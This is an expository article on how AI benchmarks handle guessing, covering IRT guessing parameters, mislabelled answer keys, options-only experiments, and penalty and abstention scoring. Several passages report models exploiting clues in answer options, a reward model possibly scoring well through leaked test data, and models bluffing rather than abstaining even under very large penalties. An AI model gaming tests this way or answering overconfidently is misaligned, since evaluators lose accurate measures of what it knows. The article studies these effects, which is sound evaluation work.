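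Human testing programmes can collect many answers per question. In *Multimodal Item Parameter Estimation using Simulated Response Probabilities*, Ormerod and Kim (2026) fitted the 3PL to maths questions at the College Board, which runs the SAT, with an average of about 2,860 student answers per question. But Fei and colleagues note that estimates of c are usually poorly determined even in human testing.

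Zhou and colleagues used 12 AI models, including four chosen because they were relatively weak, so they had 12 right-or-wrong answers per question from which to estimate four properties. If the four weak models guessed blindly on a four-option question, all of them would miss it 32% of the time, which would suggest a c near zero. At least two would get it right 26% of the time, which would suggest a c of 50% or more. Some of the high values that Zhou and colleagues link to leaked answers could therefore be due to luck.

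Refitting on random subsets of the questions tested how stable the estimates were. The new values of the guessing parameter c correlated with the originals at 0.83 to 0.88. But the same 12 models supplied the answers each time, so the test couldn't show whether a different group of models would have produced the same values.

Adding models improves the estimate of the guessing parameter c only if they make different mistakes. Ten small models from one family, trained on much the same data, may all pick the same distractor, and the fitted c will be near zero. If they all pick the right answer, c will be close to 1. Either way, the estimate reflects the model family rather than the question. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, chose their 114 models so that no two had patterns of right and wrong answers that correlated at 0.8 or more. They still warn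 that the effective number of independent test-takers is below 114. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that a benchmark score depends partly on the population of models, and that a shared leaderboard doesn't establish that its tests measure a single ability.

Some evidence suggests that about a hundred models can be enough to estimate c. Dhar and colleagues split their 102 models into random halves and estimated c from each half. The two sets of values had an average rank correlation of 0.71. However, they ran this check on the maths problems with open answers, so it doesn't show that c is equally reliable on multiple-choice questions.

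### Fixing, fitting or omitting the guessing parameter

An evaluator can avoid the estimation problem by setting c to 1/k in advance. Kearns (2025) did this in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* for 4,395 AI models on 19 groups of reasoning tasks with 2 to 19 options. Kearns applied the 3PL curve to scores on whole groups of questions rather than to single questions, and used the logarithm of model size in place of ability. Size alone explained 12% to 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the task.

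Kearns fitted another model to the transformed score log((s − c)/(1 − s)), where s is the share answered correctly and c is the share expected by chance. This model fitted better than the same model with raw scores, reducing a standard measure of misfit from 3,615 to 2,127. But the transformation introduces both the S-shape and the chance floor, so it is unclear how much of the improvement, if any, comes from the treatment of guessing. The transformation is also undefined for scores at or below chance, and some AI models score that low.

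A fixed value of c need not be 1/k. *Learning Item Embeddings and Hyperparameters for IRT Calibration via Monte Carlo EM*, a 2026 paper on fitting IRT models, describes options for a yes-or-no vocabulary test that include a single constant set by hand and separate values for real and made-up words. Separate values allow for guessing habits that differ by type of question without estimating c for every question.

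Estimating c separately improves predictions slightly. When Fei and colleagues hid a fifth of the answers at a time and predicted them from the rest, the 2PL predicted 81.6% correctly and the 3PL 82.3%. Their own model, which reached 84.0%, includes a tendency to fall back on guessing that depends on how hard a question is for a particular AI model, and a separate pattern of fallback choices for each AI model. Dhar and colleagues found that the 3PL fitted better than the 2PL in 43 of 53 combinations of test, language and subject, though the average gain was small on multiple-choice questions and close to zero on the maths problems.

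To find questions with wrong answer keys, Land and Bikel combined the two approaches. They fixed c at chance while estimating the AI models' abilities, then held those abilities constant and let c vary from question to question. Fixing c at chance in the second stage too hurt detection more than any other change they tried to the limits on the question parameters.

Other researchers use the 2PL, which has no guessing parameter. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted it to results from 102 AI models on six tests, including the four-option MMLU. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses it to choose which safety questions to ask next. With c fixed at zero, lucky answers affect the other fitted parameters instead. In the example above, the no-guessing curve made the question look easier, with a difficulty of 0.63 instead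 of 1.

With a few dozen related AI models, it seems safer to fix c at 1/k and then check whether other plausible values change the conclusion. Separate estimates are easier to defend with a hundred or more varied models, including many weak ones. The choice should make little difference when comparing models that all score above 90%.

### Whether rankings moved

Zhou and colleagues report the most striking change in rankings. They compared the order of AI models on their questions with an order based on human preferences, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. For the stronger models, τ was 0.24 with all 41,871 questions and 0.90 with the 1,000 that had the most Fisher information. With the weak models included, τ rose only from 0.64 to 0.69. The improvement came from dropping uninformative questions, and they did not test whether allowing for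 guessing contributed to it.

Hofmann and colleagues tested their method on saved versions of six AI models from different points in training. The method estimates ability with the 2PL, an IRT model, and picks questions to suit each AI model. They estimated a version's rank from one test and checked it against its rank on another test of the same ability. With 50 questions per test, the average error was 8.8 places, compared with 15.2 for Anchor Points, an earlier method of choosing a small set of questions. They attribute the better agreement to the IRT ability estimates, and say the choice of questions made scores steadier. Since the 2PL has no guessing parameter, the results show that rankings can change for reasons unrelated to guessing.

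Only Dhar and colleagues isolated the effect of c. They used Global MMLU, a translated version of MMLU, with 103 AI models of under 20 billion parameters. For each language and subject, they kept the most informative half of the questions, ranked held-out AI models by their accuracy on that half, and compared this ranking with the ranking on all the questions. The median rank correlation was 1.00 when they chose questions with the 1PL and 0.78 when they used difficulty and discrimination from the 3PL. Adding c to the selection lowered it to 0.69, about the same as choosing questions at random. On the maths problems, adding c changed almost nothing.

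That result is a reason to be wary of using c to shorten a test, but it doesn't show that the new order was wrong. The full-test order used as the standard was based on number-right scores, which include lucky guesses. The shortened tests also had only about 33 questions each.

In Wang and Bao's human data, allowing for guessing hardly mattered for total scores. Students' number-right scores and fitted abilities lay almost on a straight line (R² = 0.994), even though the guessing parameter c varied widely between questions. None of these studies gives reason to expect that allowing for guessing would reorder the leading AI models.

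### Mislabelled questions and the upper limit

An AI model near the top of a test has few lucky guesses to lose, but it can lose points to faulty questions. The four-parameter model (4PL) allows for this by replacing the ceiling of 1 with an upper limit, d:

P = c + (d − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here d is the probability that an extremely able test-taker gives the answer marked correct in the key. It is below 1 if the question is ambiguous, if able test-takers sometimes make careless mistakes, or if the key is wrong.

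Lowering d to 0.95 in the example question cuts the information at θ = 3 by 60%, from 0.075 to 0.030, whereas guessing had cut it by 26%.

Land and Bikel fitted the 4PL to find wrong answer keys among 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. For most questions they fitted the curve twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. If d = 0 fitted better, more capable models were less likely to agree with the key, and the question was flagged for review. This flagged 874 questions, about 5% of those tested. GPT-5.4 then reviewed the 200 most suspicious, reading other models' arguments for both answers. It judged the key wrong in 95% of the cases with a clear verdict. The method needs a varied group of AI models. Precision among the top 100 questions was 98% with all 114 models, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven.

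Their data included 165 GPQA Diamond questions, and six of them went on the list. They counted all six as false alarms because they had assumed the experts' keys were right. On these questions, weak models answered almost at random, while strong ones settled on the same distractor. That could mean a wrong key or a very good distractor, and data that record only whether each answer was marked right or wrong can't distinguish the two.

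If all six keys were wrong, a model that knew every answer would score 96.4%. The best score reported so far, 96.3%, would be almost at that ceiling. The next table compares the size of this adjustment with the correction for guessing, assuming that 3.6% of the keys are wrong and that nobody's answers match them.

| | Number-right score | After correcting for guessing | After removing questions with wrong keys |
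|---|---|---|---|
| Experts with PhDs | 65% | 53.3% | 67.5% |
| Model | 95% | 93.3% | 98.6% |

Guessing affects the experts' scores far more than wrong answer keys do. For the model, wrong keys could matter about twice as much as guessing, and they lower its score while guessing raises it. Wrong keys would also account for most of the model's errors, so a claim that it makes a seventh as many errors as experts could understate its lead. The six suspect questions give only a rough estimate of this effect, and specialists would have to check each key to determine how many are wrong.

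A low upper limit, d, can also mean that a question was too hard for the models in the study. Zhou and colleagues found low upper limits on GPQA Diamond and blamed vague or flawed questions. The strongest models they tested dated from around 2024. Newer models have scored above 95% on the same test, so most of its questions must be answerable as written.

An AI model can also gain points by matching wrong answer keys. Land and Bikel tested this on benchmarks of which answer people prefer. They found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model trained to score other models' answers, agreed with suspected wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. The Skywork model may have seen the test data in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these tests. When a model scores above the ceiling that wrong keys should impose, an evaluator has reason to look for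 leaked answers.

### Putting people and AI models on one scale

An evaluator could fit one IRT scale to the answers of both experts and AI models, then compare their abilities on it. PATCH is an attempt to do this with AI models and school pupils. The comparison works only if a person and an AI model of equal ability have the same chance of getting each question right.

Suppose a test mixes questions on remembered facts with questions on reading diagrams. An AI model gets 90% of the fact questions and 50% of the diagram questions right, while experts get 60% and 80%. If the test has equal numbers of each type, the model and the experts both score 70%. The model leads by 80% to 65% if three-quarters of the questions are about facts, but the experts lead by 75% to 60% if three-quarters are about diagrams. A single ability scale would hide the fact that who scores higher depends on the mix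 of questions the test's makers chose.

Psychometricians say a question shows differential item functioning when two groups of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly. To find such questions, an analyst picks anchor questions that seem to work the same way for both groups and uses them to put both groups on the same scale. The analyst then estimates the difficulty of every other question separately for each group and checks whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

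Dhar and colleagues used this test to compare language versions of questions rather than to compare people with AI models. Their anchors were the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages. Of the remaining questions, 48% of the maths problems and 32% of the Global MMLU questions differed significantly in difficulty from the English version. On Global MMLU, the share ranged from 21% for Spanish to 69% for Swahili. Among the affected questions on both tests, the average shift was equivalent to a change of about 38 percentage points in the chance of a right answer. These differences appeared even though the same AI models answered what were meant to be the same questions, so it would be surprising if question difficulty varied less between people and AI models.

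The study tested only difficulty, because testing the guessing parameter, c, for individual questions would have required many more than its hundred or so AI models. Comparing AI models with experts requires enough answers from both groups, and specialists are expensive to recruit. A question's guessing parameter could easily differ between the two groups, since language models may not choose the distractors that chemists, for example, often choose.

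Even a large study could miss an advantage that made every question, including the anchors, easier for AI models by the same amount for a reason unrelated to the ability being measured. Aligning the scales would make that advantage look like higher ability, and the analyst would find no unusual questions. Detecting this would require evidence from outside the test, such as how well the same people and models do on real work in the subject.

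## Experiments that hide the question or the options

A guessing parameter fitted to a table of answers shows how often weak test-takers get a question right, but not how they do it. Researchers can learn more by changing the test. If a model still beats chance when they hide the question, something in the options is helping it. If its score falls when they hide the options, it may have relied on them. Experiments have found both effects and suggest that 1/k is too low a floor for AI models on some widely used tests, though they don't settle what the right floor is.

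### Training a model on the options alone

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options with the question hidden. If a test came with separate training questions, they trained on those. Otherwise they split the test at random, trained on one half and measured accuracy on the other. Testing on new questions shows whether the model has learned patterns that carry over from one set of options to the next, rather than memorised the answers it was trained on.

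The table gives this choices-only accuracy for five tests. SuperGPQA is an AI-assisted expansion of GPQA, MMMU-Pro consists of questions about images, and TruthfulQA v2 covers popular misconceptions.

| Test | Options | Chance baseline | Choices-only accuracy | After correcting for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 10% | 34% | 27% |
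| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |

On MMMU-Pro, the model saw neither the question nor the image and still chose correctly about half the time.

The trained model did slightly better on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, although MMLU-Pro has more options. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra distractors in MMLU-Pro, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that AI-written distractors are easier to tell apart from right answers. They got 61% on a version of MMLU in which an AI model had written the questions and all the options. The tests also have different questions, so the distractors may not explain the whole difference.

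One simple clue in the original TruthfulQA was that the right answer was often the odd one out. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) cites a decision tree (a program that applies a short series of fixed rules) that scored almost 80% on the test without using the questions. The test's makers responded with the two-option version in the table.

Removing clues is harder than finding them. Other researchers had filtered HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, because models did too well when given only the options. Models with no special training scored lower on the filtered version, GoldenSwag, but after training, Qwen3-4B scored higher on GoldenSwag (93%) than on the original (87%).

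Chandak and colleagues treat their figures as a lower limit on how many questions someone could answer from the options alone, since a better classifier might find more clues. But the figures don't measure how much other models use those clues. Without the extra training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model that can see the question may also not need the clues.

### Inferring the hidden question

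Models with no special training can do well without the question too, though not always by exploiting clues. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models on 1,000 questions each from MMLU, SuperGPQA and ARC, a test of school science. Each model answered with and without the question, and with and without step-by-step reasoning. Given only the options, all 12 scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC.

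When models saw only the choices, reasoning significantly raised accuracy in only 15 of the 36 combinations of model and test, compared with at least 25 when the question was visible. Making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer added little. This suggests that reasoning doesn't mainly help models find clues in the choices, since that should raise choices-only accuracy a great deal. On SuperGPQA, three models scored about the same with and without the question when they answered immediately, so clues might account for much of their normal score, but reasoning widened the gap between the two scores.

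The researchers then read 180 reasoning traces from three models on ARC questions and labelled the strategies in them. In some traces, the model relied on shallow cues, such as which number looked "messiest". In others, it recalled facts about each option, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. Given only "oil", "coal", "trees" and "aluminum", one model guessed that the question was about renewable resources and picked trees.

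When a model guessed at the hidden question and then chose the right option, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it chose a wrong option, the figures were 9% and 13%. These percentages cover only the traces that guessed at the question, and many traces used other strategies. On ARC, traces with shallow cues were also more likely to end in a wrong answer. These findings depend on the traces reflecting how the models chose. The traces passed three standard checks, but Balepur and colleagues treat them only as soft evidence.

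A model that reconstructs a question from its options and then answers it has shown knowledge of the subject. It would probably have answered correctly if it had seen the question, so deducting such successes as luck would understate what it knows. Picking an option because it differs from the others doesn't require that knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro got one question right by picking "car engine", the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked a glass bottle, which was wrong.

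A model that seems to infer a question may instead be remembering it. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) asked models to reconstruct medical exam questions from the options. Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded on 26.8%, GPT-5.6 Luna on 25.9% and the weakest model on 9.3%. When the questions were restored, models scored 7.4 points higher on those they could reconstruct than on the rest. Memory could explain the gap, or some questions could be easier both to reconstruct and to answer. Either way, most correct answers were to questions the models couldn't reconstruct.

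### Asking without the options

Hiding the options tests more directly whether a model can produce an answer, but it also makes grading harder. Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, in which a second model checks whether the reply means the same thing as a reference answer. The second model doesn't need to be able to answer the question itself.

They first tried this on MATH, a set of competition problems, because a rule-based program can check those answers reliably. They measured how well each grading method agreed with the program using Scott's π, which allows for agreement by chance:

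π = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of cases in which two graders agree, and Pₑ is the share expected if both graded at random. If the two graders mark shares p and q of the replies correct, with average m = (p + q)/2, then Pₑ = m² + (1 − m)². The formula has the same form as the chance-corrected score, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Suppose a model can really solve 50 of 100 problems. On a multiple-choice version, it gets those 50 right and another 30 by using the options. The two sets of marks agree on 70 problems, but π is only 0.155/0.455, or 0.34, because m is 0.65 and Pₑ is 0.545.

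For Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest MATH problems, multiple choice had a π of 0.26. Answer matching reached 0.97 with a matching model of only 1.7 billion parameters. DeepSeek v3, a far larger model, scored only 0.72 when it judged the replies without a reference answer. Ranking the options by their probability, without showing them to the model, scored lowest, at 0.07.

The comparison somewhat favors answer matching, because the matching model grades the same written reply as the rule-based program, whereas multiple choice requires a new reply to a different prompt. Even two free replies from one model wouldn't always agree. Still, in 85% of the disagreements between multiple choice and the program, only multiple choice gave credit, and random variation wouldn't be so one-sided.

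Without their options, many multiple-choice questions make no sense or have several acceptable answers. Two of the researchers in Chandak and colleagues' study therefore rated every GPQA Diamond question for whether it was specific enough and had a unique answer, and the team kept 126 of the 198. For MMLU-Pro, a model first removed unsuitable questions, then two people rated a sample of 800, of which 493 were kept. Questions with numerical answers were more likely to pass this filtering. A large share of MMLU-Pro's law, psychology and history questions were removed, so the results are less informative about those subjects. The raters also relied on web searches and calculators for questions outside their expertise.

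On the 126 GPQA Diamond questions, accuracy fell by over 20% across models when they had to answer without options, and the best model scored 60%. If that model had known 60% of the answers and guessed blindly on the rest, it would have scored 70% with options. A fall of over 20% means it scored more than 75% with options, even if the figure is relative rather than in points, so the options seem to have helped it by more than blind guessing would. Llama 4 Scout and WizardLM 2 also dropped in the ranking without options, while some of OpenAI's smaller models rose.

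Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 60% figure can't show how today's leading models, which score above 95% with answer options, would score without the options.

### Newer models without options

Nananukul and Kejriwal's medical study covers newer models. In September 2026, they gave 12 models 2,576 four-option questions with and without the options, and used Claude Sonnet 5 to grade the answers given without options. The average score fell from 82.3% with options to 50.9% without them. GPT-5.6 Luna, the strongest model without options, fell from about 90% to about 66%, judging by the study's scores and costs per correct answer. The two models specialised in medicine fell the most, by 37.6 and 40 percentage points.

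Raman and colleagues offer a way to separate blind guessing from other help. They define exploitation, E, from a model's accuracy with options, A, and without them, F. Their formula can be rearranged as

E = A − [F + (1 − F)/k]

The term in square brackets is the score of someone who knows a share F of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest. For the average medical score, it is 50.9 + 49.1/4, or 63.2%. The actual score was 82.3%, so E is about 19 points. For GPT-5.6 Luna, E is about 15 points. The standard correction would lower the average score to 76.4%, far above the 50.9% the models scored without options.

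Clues explain only part of the 19-point fall, because partial knowledge also contributes. Nananukul and Kejriwal also asked every question in their three sets without options, including any that need them. On GPQA Diamond, raters rejected 36% of the questions as unsuitable for asking without options. If the medical exams contain many such questions, the fall exaggerates how much the options helped.

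The study also compares the models with human experts. On the US licensing exam questions, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 94.7% and experts scored 87%, both with options. Experts would probably score lower without options too, so comparing the model's free-response score with their 87% would understate the model's performance relative to theirs.

The gap between formats may be smaller for stronger models. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compares the two formats on questions about the news. The average gap was 11.0 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 21.3 for GPT-4o mini. But the gap varied by language, and it reached 32 points for GPT-5 in Arabic. Blind guessing alone would produce some of the difference in gaps between strong and weak models.

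Options can also help a model detect its own mistakes. Chandak and colleagues saw models first solve a question as if it had no options, then try again or check each option if their answer wasn't listed. This makes replies to multiple-choice questions longer, so answer matching often costs no more overall, even with the extra grading.

Raman and colleagues tested 27 models on 15 tests and varied whether the models reasoned before or after seeing the answer options. When models reasoned only before seeing the options, their multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to their free-response performance. Large models that could reason after seeing the options tended to do much better on multiple choice than in free response. Evaluators normally run reasoning models this way, and these models can't simply stop reasoning when the options appear.

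### Changing the options

Varying k, the number of options, also tests the 1/k floor. *ArchitectureIQ* (2026), a test of intuition about training neural networks, rebuilds its questions with 2, 3, 5 and 10 options. If a model knows a share a of the answers and guesses the rest at random, it should score a + (1 − a)/k. This formula fitted the scores of all four models closely, with an R² of at least 0.94. The fit also included a one-option version, on which every model must score 100%, as the formula predicts, and this inflates the R². The result still suggests that 1/k can be a reasonable floor on some tests.

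In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) instead combined the options of several related questions into a single list and asked models to match each question to its answer. The list has 20 options for five GPQA questions and 30 for three MMLU-Pro questions. A model that recognises the right answer should do as well as before, but one that picks the most plausible of the original options now has more options to choose from.

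The expected scores below assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, first among the question's own options and then among the whole list.

| Model and test | Original options | Expected with combined options | Actual with combined options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, MMLU-Pro | 89.8% | 89.0% | 88.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B, MMLU-Pro | 72.5% | 70.5% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPQA | 88.7% | 85.7% | 81.2% |
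| Gemma 4 26B, GPQA | 51.1% | 38.1% | 37.6% |

On MMLU-Pro, all 11 models did worse than expected, though Gemini 3.8 Flash fell short by less than a point. On GPQA, seven of the 11 did better than expected. One likely reason is that models can often tell which options belong to which question, so their guesses aren't spread over the whole list. Blind guessing is therefore enough to explain most models' losses on GPQA but not on MMLU-Pro. This fits the high choices-only accuracy on MMLU-Pro and Chandak and colleagues' statement that GPQA's makers took care to avoid clues.

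A longer prompt doesn't seem to explain the losses. When Eltahir and colleagues filled the answer list on a reading test with unrelated answers, every text model did at least as well as on the original questions. But combining related questions adds tempting new distractors, so a model can lose points even if it hadn't used clues before. The models also ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and might do better with more reasoning.

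Other researchers replace one of the options with "None of the above". Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *WiCkeD*, chose the option at random, so on a four-option question the new option is correct a quarter of the time. They left a question unchanged if one of its distractors was a second-best answer, because that distractor would become the best answer if the correct one were removed. The scores of 18 open models fell by about 12 points on average. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 74.7% to 54.9%, while Llama 3.1 70B, which had started only two points ahead, fell to 67.0%. GPT-4o, tested with step-by-step reasoning on three versions of MMLU, lost 3.9 points.

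The number of options stays the same in this test, so a lower chance baseline can't explain the loss. Ruling out the other options is no longer enough to find the answer, because the remaining option may also be wrong. A tendency to avoid "None of the above" may also contribute. Elhady and colleagues cite evidence that people avoid it even when it is correct. Raman and colleagues found that adding "None of the above" reduced the advantage of reasoning with the options in view, but making the distractors harder didn't reliably do so.

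Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, suggest that models may choose the least wrong option without judging it to be right. Results from Eltahir and colleagues fit this. When they replaced the right answers to some questions on the reading test with "none of these", the 11 models still chose a wrong option between 10% and 56% of the time. On a normal test, where one option is always right, a model can earn full credit by choosing the least wrong one.

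Models may also favor one answer letter. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*, found that GPT-2 answered "A" to almost every MMLU question and scored 23.1%, close to chance. They built four versions of the test, each with a different letter that is never correct, and counted a model's lowest score, so always choosing the same letter earns zero. GPT-2's score fell to 0.7% and Mistral's fell from 39.3% to 27.3%, but Llama 3's fell by little more than a point. The models tested were all small by current standards, so the effect may be weaker in newer ones.

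### What a higher floor does to a score

The standard correction turns a score p into (p − f)/(1 − f), where the floor f is usually 1/k for questions with k options. If f is 10%, the usual floor for MMLU-Pro, a score of 85% becomes 75/90, or 83%. If f is instead the 41% that Chandak and colleagues' trained model scored from the options alone, the corrected score is 44/59, or 75%.

| Floor on MMLU-Pro | 60% becomes | 85% becomes | 95% becomes |
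|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (blind guessing) | 56% | 83% | 94% |
| 23% (Qwen3-4B, options only, no special training) | 48% | 81% | 94% |
| 41% (Qwen3-4B, trained on options only) | 32% | 75% | 92% |

The choice of floor matters greatly for a score of 60% but changes 95% by only about three points.

The 75% shows how the score would change under a deliberately harsh assumption. It isn't an estimate of what the model knows, because the 41% comes from a different model that was specially trained to pick answers without seeing the questions. The model that scored 85% may use fewer clues, or none when it can see the question. The formula also assumes that clues work as often on the questions a model doesn't know as on the rest. If clues are more common on easy questions, which the model would have got right anyway, 75% is too low.

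A worse case is possible. A stronger model might find clues that Qwen3-4B missed, and clues might be more common on the questions the stronger model doesn't know. In the extreme case, clues would supply 41 of its 85 points and knowledge only 44.

If models and people have different floors, correcting for guessing could reverse a claim that a model outperforms experts. Suppose that experts score 80% on the same test, five points below the model. With a floor of 10% for both, the model still leads after correction, by 83% to 78%. If the model's floor is 41% and the experts' is 10%, the experts lead by 78% to 75%. The earlier result that correcting for guessing can't reverse a ranking holds only when everyone has the same floor. People can exploit clues in the options too, so the experts' floor may also be above 10%. An evaluator could test this by giving the options alone to both the model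 and a group of comparable experts, then comparing their scores on the full versions of the questions that neither could answer from the options.

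## Experiments with penalties, abstention and stated confidence

Hiding the question or the options helps show how a model picks an answer. Researchers can also change the scoring rule and tell the model about it to see what it does when it is unsure. Under number-right scoring, an unsure model has no reason to abstain.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice on a test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, whatever the test-taker believes about the answers. They argue that developers who tune models to do well on such tests are teaching them to bluff. Nine of the ten widely used tests they surveyed, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, mark replies as either right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

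### The penalty for a chosen confidence threshold

Let c be the probability that a test-taker's best answer is right, and suppose that a wrong answer costs λ points and a skipped question earns zero. Answering then earns c − λ(1 − c) on average, which is above zero only when

c > λ/(1 + λ)

To make answering pay only above a confidence of t, a tester sets λ/(1 + λ) equal to t and solves for the penalty:

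λ = t/(1 − t)

If the threshold t is 1/k, the success rate of a blind guess, the penalty is (1/k)/(1 − 1/k) = 1/(k − 1), which is the deduction in formula scoring.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Equivalent rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Number-right scoring |
| 0.10 | 1/9 | Formula scoring, ten options |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | Formula scoring, four options |
| 0.50 | 1 | |
| 0.75 | 3 | |
| 0.90 | 9 | |

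Kalai and colleagues (2025) give a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.

A model taking a test of 100 four-option questions might be 90% sure of its answers to 60 of them, 50% sure on another 20 and guessing blindly on the last 20. If its confidence is accurate and it answers everything, it should get 69 right. Formula scoring lowers that to 58.7 points. Skipping the 20 blind guesses leaves the expected score at 58.7, and skipping the 50% answers as well lowers it to 52. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the expected score is −24 if the model answers everything and 36 if it answers only the 60 questions it is 90% sure of.

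Formula scoring therefore penalizes wrong answers too lightly to make a model skip questions on which it has partial knowledge. A tester who wants the model to answer only when it is fairly sure needs a much larger penalty.

Kalai and colleagues propose writing the threshold and the penalty into each question's instructions. They note that without a stated threshold, a cautious model and a bold one can each be best under a different unstated preference. The later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026), calls tests with stated penalties "open rubric" evaluations and suggests making such versions of existing tests.

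### Six scoring schemes on 31 models

*Check The Scoreboard* compares number-right scoring with six alternatives borrowed from education. The researchers ran 31 models on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, and the prompt for each scheme described how the model would be scored. The last column below, calculated from the scoring rules, shows the score someone with no knowledge would get on four-option questions.

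| Scheme | Reply | Points | Blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative marking | One answer, or abstain | 1 if right, −1/(k − 1) if wrong, 0 for abstaining | 0 on average |
| Elimination | A list of options judged wrong | The share of distractors listed, or 0 if the right option is on the list | Up to 33% |
| Elimination with a penalty | The same list | 1/(k − 1) for each distractor, −1 for the right option | 0 on average |
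| Confidence-based marking | An answer and a confidence level | Low: 1 or 0. Middle: 2 or −2. High: 3 or −6 | 0.25 points out of 3 at low confidence |
| Probability allocation | A probability for every option | Brier score, based on the squared gaps between the probabilities and the truth | An even spread earns the same whichever option is right |
| Answer until correct | Repeated attempts, with notice of each error | (r − 1)/(k − 1), where r options remain when the model picks the right one | 50% with unlimited attempts |

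Blind guessing earns more under two of these schemes than under number-right scoring. Under plain elimination, crossing out two of four options at random keeps the right one half the time, and each success earns two-thirds of a point. Under answer until correct, a guesser is equally likely to succeed on any attempt and so averages half marks. The study fixed the number of attempts, which lowers that average.

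Confidence-based marking also has thresholds. An answer with probability c of being right earns an average of c marks at the low confidence level, 4c − 2 at the middle level and 9c − 6 at the high level. The middle level is therefore best when c is between 67% and 80%, and the high level is best above 80%.

The prompt for elimination with a penalty doesn't quite match the scoring rule. In the prompt, eliminating a distractor earns 1 point and eliminating the right option loses k points, but on that scale the rule in the table deducts only k − 1. A model that took the prompt literally would be slightly too reluctant to eliminate options.

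The next table shows how closely each ranking of the models agrees with the number-right ranking, where 1 means the same order. The ARC figures come from the study, and the MMLU figures are calculated from the ranks it lists.

| Change | ARC | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Number-right scoring, reworded prompt | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Confidence-based marking | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Negative marking | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Elimination with a penalty | 0.80 | 0.94 |
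| Elimination | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Probability allocation | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Answer until correct | 0.86 | 0.90 |

On ARC, negative marking changed the models' ranking no more than rewording the prompt did. Elimination, probability allocation and answer-until-correct changed it more. But 23 of the 31 models scored between 95% and 98.1% on ARC, so a small change in score can move a model many places. The rankings shifted less on MMLU, where scores are more spread out.

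Under probability allocation, GLM-4.6 fell from 13th to 30th on MMLU, and that drop alone accounts for 60% of the squared rank differences used to calculate the correlation. The model answered 87.5% of the questions correctly under number-right scoring but scored only 0.461 when it had to give probabilities. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 75.4% to almost zero. Drops this large seem more likely to come from replies in the wrong format than from a lack of knowledge.

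Negative marking barely changed the overall order, but it put cautious models at a disadvantage. Command R+ abstained more than any other model on all three tests. It scored 75.1% on MMLU under number-right scoring, which the correction formula would lower to 66.8%. Under negative marking, when it could abstain, it scored only 61.8%. It probably skipped questions on which it would have done better than chance, as timid people do on school tests. GPT-5 rarely abstained, and its score of 92.0% under negative marking was almost exactly what the formula predicts from its number-right score.

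On both ARC and MMLU, six of the ten models that abstained least were GPT models. Most models abstained more on the harder SuperGPQA, so they had some sense of which questions they might get wrong. The stronger GPT models also readily changed their answers when told of an error, whereas GPT-5 Nano seldom did.

Answer-until-correct scoring agreed best with LLM Arena, a ranking based on users' votes. In a follow-up on ARC with some of the models, its correlation with that ranking was 0.86, compared with 0.79 for number-right scoring. The researchers suggest that users value models that respond well to feedback. The scheme could therefore help predict popularity, but it is a poor basis for claims about expert knowledge because it gives generous credit for guessing.

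### Whether models respond to the stakes

Negative marking tests only one mild penalty. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalty from 0 to 100 points on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. At a penalty of 100, answering improves the expected score only above 99% confidence, but the models still answered almost every question. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

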